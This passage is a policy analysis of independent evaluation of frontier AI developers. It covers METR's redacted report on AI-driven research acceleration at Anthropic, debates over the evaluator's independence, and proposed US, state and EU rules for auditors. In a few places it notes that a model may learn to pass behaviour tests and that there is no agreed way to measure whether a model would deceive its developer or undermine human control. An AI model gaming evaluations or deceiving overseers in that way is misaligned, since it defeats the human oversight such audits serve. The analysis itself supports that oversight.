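Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR estimated that this number had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

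When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave that figure little weight, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may not work.

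### The redacted evidence

The public figures alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR judged the true acceleration to be about twofold, based partly on evidence it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and used that right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

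Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling models safely, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Associated Press reporting cited by Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

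This is partly a safety argument, consistent with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. A competitor that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research could copy the method, and the whole industry would move faster. But Anthropic would also lose money if competitors caught up, so it had a commercial reason to redact the same passages. The case for redaction seems strongest for details of algorithms. A forecast seems less useful to competitors, although it might show them which kinds of research Anthropic expected to succeed.

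The missing evidence may also be less conclusive than readers imagine. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, and acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than was ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

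Officials who rely on METR's public reports also get the redacted version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A British parliamentary committee requested the full text in November.

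Showing the evidence to legislators in confidence would let someone besides METR check its judgement without informing Anthropic's competitors. American law similarly lets the nuclear safety board read the Energy Department's internal drafts but bars it from publishing them. Legislators would need technical staff to interpret the evidence, and Congress has had few people for such work since it closed the OTA.

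### Disagreements over risk reports

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but thought the report had not shown it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

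METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version of the report, so METR also wrote an updated review, but it recommended that people read the original review. This was sensible because the updated review alone would have shown readers only METR's opinion of a better report than the one Anthropic first wrote.

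METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. By November METR was describing such omissions in detail.

The next disagreement was over how much AI had sped up research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative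 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's analysis supported. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have pointed this out, which is a good argument for letting evaluators see private documents.

The difference also mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration".

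On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The announcement came five days after METR's reports, but that does not show the reports caused it, and Anthropic did not concede that METR had been right about July.

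### Gyges's case against METR

In September, soon after Amodei promised to bring in evaluators, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges thought the comparison so misleading that it amounted to an attempt to avoid real oversight.

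Gyges objects mainly to METR's social ties to AI companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Accountants would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they audited people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges doubts that METR's staff could meet the same standard. These ties are a more intimate version of the social networks that Kwak thought could sway bank regulators.

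Gyges also traces a financial connection between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the centre from which METR separated. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits being unable to prove it. METR's rule on donations, as stated on its website, covers employees of AI companies but does not mention their investors.

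METR told reporters it had about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thought only a tiny fraction of the 35 worked directly on evaluating models. That may be an underestimate, since METR's website now lists about 25 technical staff. The $71 million will let it hire more. The study of Anthropic's research took roughly 27 weeks of one person's time. Six people working there all year could complete perhaps ten studies of that size, enough to examine the most important questions but not to monitor the whole company.

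Finally, Gyges argues correctly that Anthropic can tell METR to leave at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Good work by METR would not change this. But legal powers would not solve the social problem. The official in Kwak's story who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" worked for a regulator with plenty of legal authority. METR could address its social ties without waiting for a law. Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm, which it can afford, to review its conflicts of interest in public.

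Friendship does not seem to have made METR's reviews worthless. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November, and published what it could about the redactions. Some of its findings also surprised its own staff. Mowshowitz points out that the METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that METR simply confirms what its staff and their friends already believe. But Anthropic may welcome a high estimate of its speed, since investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that cost the company money or delayed a model would be a better test of METR's independence.

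### Evidence instead of verdicts

Nine days after Gyges's essay, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, proposed a different role for evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to check. Researchers also have no settled way of measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests.

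Cotra thinks evaluators should therefore behave more like scientists, investigating important questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Companies would then learn from each other's safety methods. They mostly learn from what others publish, because it is hard to exchange details privately for social and legal reasons. Researchers outside the industry could also join the debate. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than company employees from moving quickly.

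Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders assess the evaluators. If METR gave only a verdict, they could not tell whether it had been careful, or whether a company had picked a friendly assessor. If it also published its evidence and methods, they would still have to trust it not to lie, but they could judge its reasoning themselves. This partly answers Gyges, because readers who can check a report have less reason to care whom its writers live with. But social ties can also affect which questions an evaluator asks and which evidence it looks for.

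Cotra accepted that redactions and limited staff would always leave gaps. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came close to her ideal. METR described its methods but did not publish its code or the prompts it had given to AI agents, and she thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

METR could not meet that standard at Anthropic six weeks later. Its report contained a verdict, some supporting evidence and a list of the evidence Anthropic had removed. Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but its redactions withheld more of the evidence than of the conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of unpublished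 data.

### Proposed terms for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out terms that would prevent some of these problems. They point out that other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, already admit outside inspectors. They want inspections of AI companies to begin with how the companies monitor their own AI agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether their models behave as intended throughout development.

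Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. They could also ask for anything else, and a company that refused would have to give a specific reason. Assessments would run continuously, since a company's systems can change a great deal within months. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, evaluators could return at intervals and stay as long as each review required. A serious incident would lead to a separate investigation.

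At least every three months, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet followed. The company would see the report first and could redact only sensitive information, under a narrow definition agreed in advance. It could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

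METR's autumn agreement already included that last protection, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. A narrower definition of sensitive information might not have changed the result much, since most definitions would probably cover information that helps competitors. But it would have required Anthropic to explain why each redacted passage qualified. Someone would also have to settle disputes over the definition, and if the company had the final word, it could gradually expand what it redacts.

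The proposals also address companies' worry that evaluators working in their offices may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. They also suggest cooling-off periods to protect intellectual property. If these periods applied to jobs at the assessed company as well as its competitors, they would discourage evaluators from negotiating with a future employer while judging its work.

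Each company would make one senior employee responsible for responding to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish its plans for following the recommendations. This would help when managers ignored a problem that the directors took seriously, but it would help less when the directors also wanted to move quickly.

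As embedded assessments develop, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. METR could then raise a concern there when a company rejected its advice, an option it didn't have when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. But a company might respond by being more careful about what it showed METR, or by declining to renew the arrangement. The government body would also need the power to act on a warning, and neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a company from using a model internally.

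## Laws and standards for independent AI evaluators

METR works inside Anthropic on terms the two organisations negotiated, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. In 2026 legislators in several American states and in Congress tried to set such terms by law. Many of their bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against set criteria. Illinois made yearly audits compulsory for the largest developers, while California decided to approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed evaluators. All three measures let the developer choose its evaluator, much as companies choose their financial auditors.

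### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but not to hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law covers developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that in one incident a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to check that it complies.

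The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all "reasonably necessary" materials, including full versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. But the developer can require auditors to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. An auditor without notes might struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

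The developer publishes the audit report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and anything that could threaten security or public safety. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. Even the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, has a right only to the redacted report. The audit provisions do not name anyone to license auditors or disqualify bad ones. A developer that finds its auditor too demanding can hire another the following year.

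The bill was even looser in May. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said then that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, CNHI reported. The final version requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience employing specialists in frontier model safety. Auditors check whether the developer has a framework on the required subjects and follows it, but not whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that promised little could pass.

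### California: approved auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 was originally much more ambitious. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, which legislators dropped in August 2026. The software trade group BSA welcomed that change but still thought it premature for a state to create its own framework for IVOs.

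The governor signed the final version on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but its fee must not depend on the result, and it must not depend on the company for its operations or management.

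The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or give one access. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it need not report what its audits found. A developer may still want an audit, because courts can take it into account if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

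The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, and rivals will probably stop any one company from writing the criteria to suit itself. But all the companies would benefit from criteria that made audits easy to pass. California can also remove an IVO, but that auditor could still audit the same developer under the Illinois law.

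### The FRONTIER Act: federal licences

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House referred the bill to committee that day, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

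The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO continuously. The IVO would judge whether the developer had adequate safeguards and followed its own framework. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to get findings softened before officials saw them.

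A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The developer would have to give its IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would have to report any material limits on its access. The developer would publish a redacted report, but officials could read the full version. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on it. The IVO could not ask for a ruling. Nobody had the power to rule on Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November.

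The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence from the AI industry. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Neither state law gives evaluators such a direct reason to be strict. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for a careless assessment. Without some protection from lawsuits, small evaluators might refuse the work, because a single suit could bankrupt them.

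The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on audits for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets, so Congress could override that law before the first audit takes place. Overriding state laws may also make the bill harder to pass. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft in June, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

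### AEF-1: a standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the standard states that people who directly own shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it. The Illinois law is less strict about individuals. It bars the auditing organisation from having a financial interest in the developer, but only requires it to list its staff's conflicts in the report.

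AEF-1 also covers access to a system's intermediate states, such as the reasoning it produces before it answers. But the standard is voluntary, so the developer still decides whom to let in and when to ask them to leave, and a government cannot use it to get an evaluator into a company that refuses. A ban on owning shares also does not address Bak-Coleman's worry about repeat invitations.

### The European code of practice and scientific panel

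The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter asks signatories to test a model for systemic risk themselves and to have independent external evaluators test it too. The developer finds and pays the evaluator. It can skip external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered poor terms or too little time.

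The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission's AI Office. The Commission chooses its members, who must have current expertise and be independent of AI developers. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and that summer invited applications for 60 places, for renewable two-year terms.

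The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself, or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable legal power.

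However, the power belongs to the Commission. Panel members who want information from a developer must ask the Commission to request it, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert. It also decides whether to renew members' terms. An alert had little force until August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine these developers took effect.

### When the client pays

Under the American laws and the European code, developers still pay the people who check them. Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that greatly overstated its profits. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit.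 It also required the lead auditor on each account to change every five years, and audit staff to wait a year before taking a senior finance job with a client.

Kalkar and colleagues also point to the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Such cases show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is, since most audits that clients pay for do not end in scandal.

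The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of some 470 factories, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

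The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Checking may have mattered a lot, and it would be harder for AI because, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $8 million of it from one developer. The chance that the developer will hire someone else next year is 10 per cent if the evaluator publishes a favourable report and 40 per cent if it publishes a critical one. A critical report therefore costs the evaluator an expected $2.4 million, because it adds a 30 per cent chance of losing $8 million.

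Now suppose the same $8 million comes from a pooled fund, and an administrator assigns the work without regard to whether earlier findings were favourable. The evaluator is then no more likely to lose the income after a critical report than after a favourable one. The developer still pays into the fund, but it can't punish the evaluator by withdrawing its share.

A licence could have a similar effect without a fund. An evaluator caught hiding a serious problem could lose its licence, and with it a year's income of $10 million. A 24 per cent chance of being caught would then cancel out the $2.4 million it saves by keeping quiet, but regulators would have to repeat many assessments to catch evaluators that often. Having ten clients paying $800,000 each would also help, because criticising one of them would then cost only $240,000. But there are too few frontier developers for many evaluators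 to spread their income that widely.

The example assumes that the fund's administrator is neutral. If officials were 10 percentage points more likely to drop an evaluator that criticised a company they favoured, such criticism would cost the evaluator an expected $800,000. That would be weaker pressure than the developer exerts in the first case, but the evaluator would still have a reason to soften its criticism.

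### Pooled funds, rotation and cooling-off periods

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund of this kind. Developers would pay compulsory fees into it, and an administrator not controlled by developers or IVOs would choose the evaluator for each job. IVOs would bid by submitting plans. The administrator would judge their competence before comparing prices, and would rotate the work where several were suitable. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick its own. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from a large compulsory fund, though that is no reason to reject the design.

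The precedents cited for the proposal support only part of it. American companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but these fund the board's supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, a regulator that does not have to compete for the work. The Gujarat experiment is closer to the proposal because it paid private auditors from a pool and assigned them to factories. Illinois already has a simple way to collect the money because it can divide the cost of administering its law among large developers. Legislators could extend that fee to cover the audits.

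A fund could also replace payment in kind. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Rules against paying for a favourable result do not prevent a company from offering more credits next time to an evaluator it likes.

The other remedies are easier to adopt but do less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are proposing limits on their own careers. Cooling-off periods would mean losing some expertise, as the removal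 of Collin Burns from CAISI did.

Regular rotation would stop an evaluator from becoming too close to one developer. But each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems, and METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. Rotation might also achieve little if the next evaluator came from the same circle of friends. A ban on owning shares has little downside and removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it does not cover an evaluator's donors, some of whom may have invested in the company. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs disclose their funding, which would at least expose such ties.

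Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling a company advice on fixing the problems they find, following the Sarbanes-Oxley rule. This could affect consulting firms such as Accenture, which is developing an evaluation practice with Anthropic.

### Too few evaluators and immature tests

A common objection is that too few people are qualified to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the frontier companies. Strict conflict rules would shrink it further. They suggest training and certifying more evaluators, and approving each IVO only for work it can do well. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised tasks, and very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity was licensed. Illinois has no such safeguard, and its audits are due to begin in 2028 regardless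 of how many auditors are available.

The tests are also immature. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, which supports Cotra's doubts about auditing. Brundage and colleagues respond by sorting audits into four levels of assurance. They think that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report that they have too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer can't pass an assessment by withholding information.

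These are good answers if governments treat the reports as evidence, but less convincing if a law requires a firm verdict. TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois legislators that their bill would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", CNHI reported. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which would have an IVO judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Better tests could help estimate the risk, but they could not show how much risk of mass death is acceptable in return for useful software. Elected officials should make that choice and leave the IVO to estimate the risk.

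### Cost and political control

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Ten investigations a year, each using $400,000 of computing, would cost $4 million before staff costs, or about 0.12 per cent of that spending. Duplicate audits for different governments would be more wasteful. The Illinois law therefore lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law that the state has approved.

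Political control of licences is more worrying. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, and American officials have already used conflict-of-interest rules to replace advisers they disliked. Officials could use the bill's vague test of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to exclude an evaluator with unwelcome findings, since nearly all evaluators have some tie to a developer. The bill offers some protection by requiring public consultation on the licensing rules and letting expert panels advise on individual licences. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, but not of the government.

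Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the government approving its standards. This would put some distance between evaluators and politicians, but perhaps not much. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the accounting board, removed its chairman in 2021 after a change of president, and the next chair left in 2025 at the commission's request. Fixed terms, written reasons for revoking a licence and a right of appeal to a court would help.

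### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues object that the Illinois law and the federal bills focus on catastrophes and neglect more common harms. A model could unfairly reject job applicants without coming close to killing 50 people. Whether it causes harm also depends on how an employer uses it, which an audit of the developer would probably miss. They want IVOs to assess particular uses of AI as well as the models. Connecticut is trying something similar in a pilot scheme that will approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own standards.

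Concentrating on catastrophic risk makes sense while evaluators are scarce. Courts and regulators can investigate unfair hiring after it happens and order compensation, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon. Developers also tend to hold the evidence about their models' most dangerous abilities, and outsiders need special access to it, whereas an employer's hiring records can be obtained through ordinary legal demands. Hiring systems still need audits, but their auditors need to understand employment law and statistics more than biological weapons, so the two kinds of audit need not compete for the same few experts.
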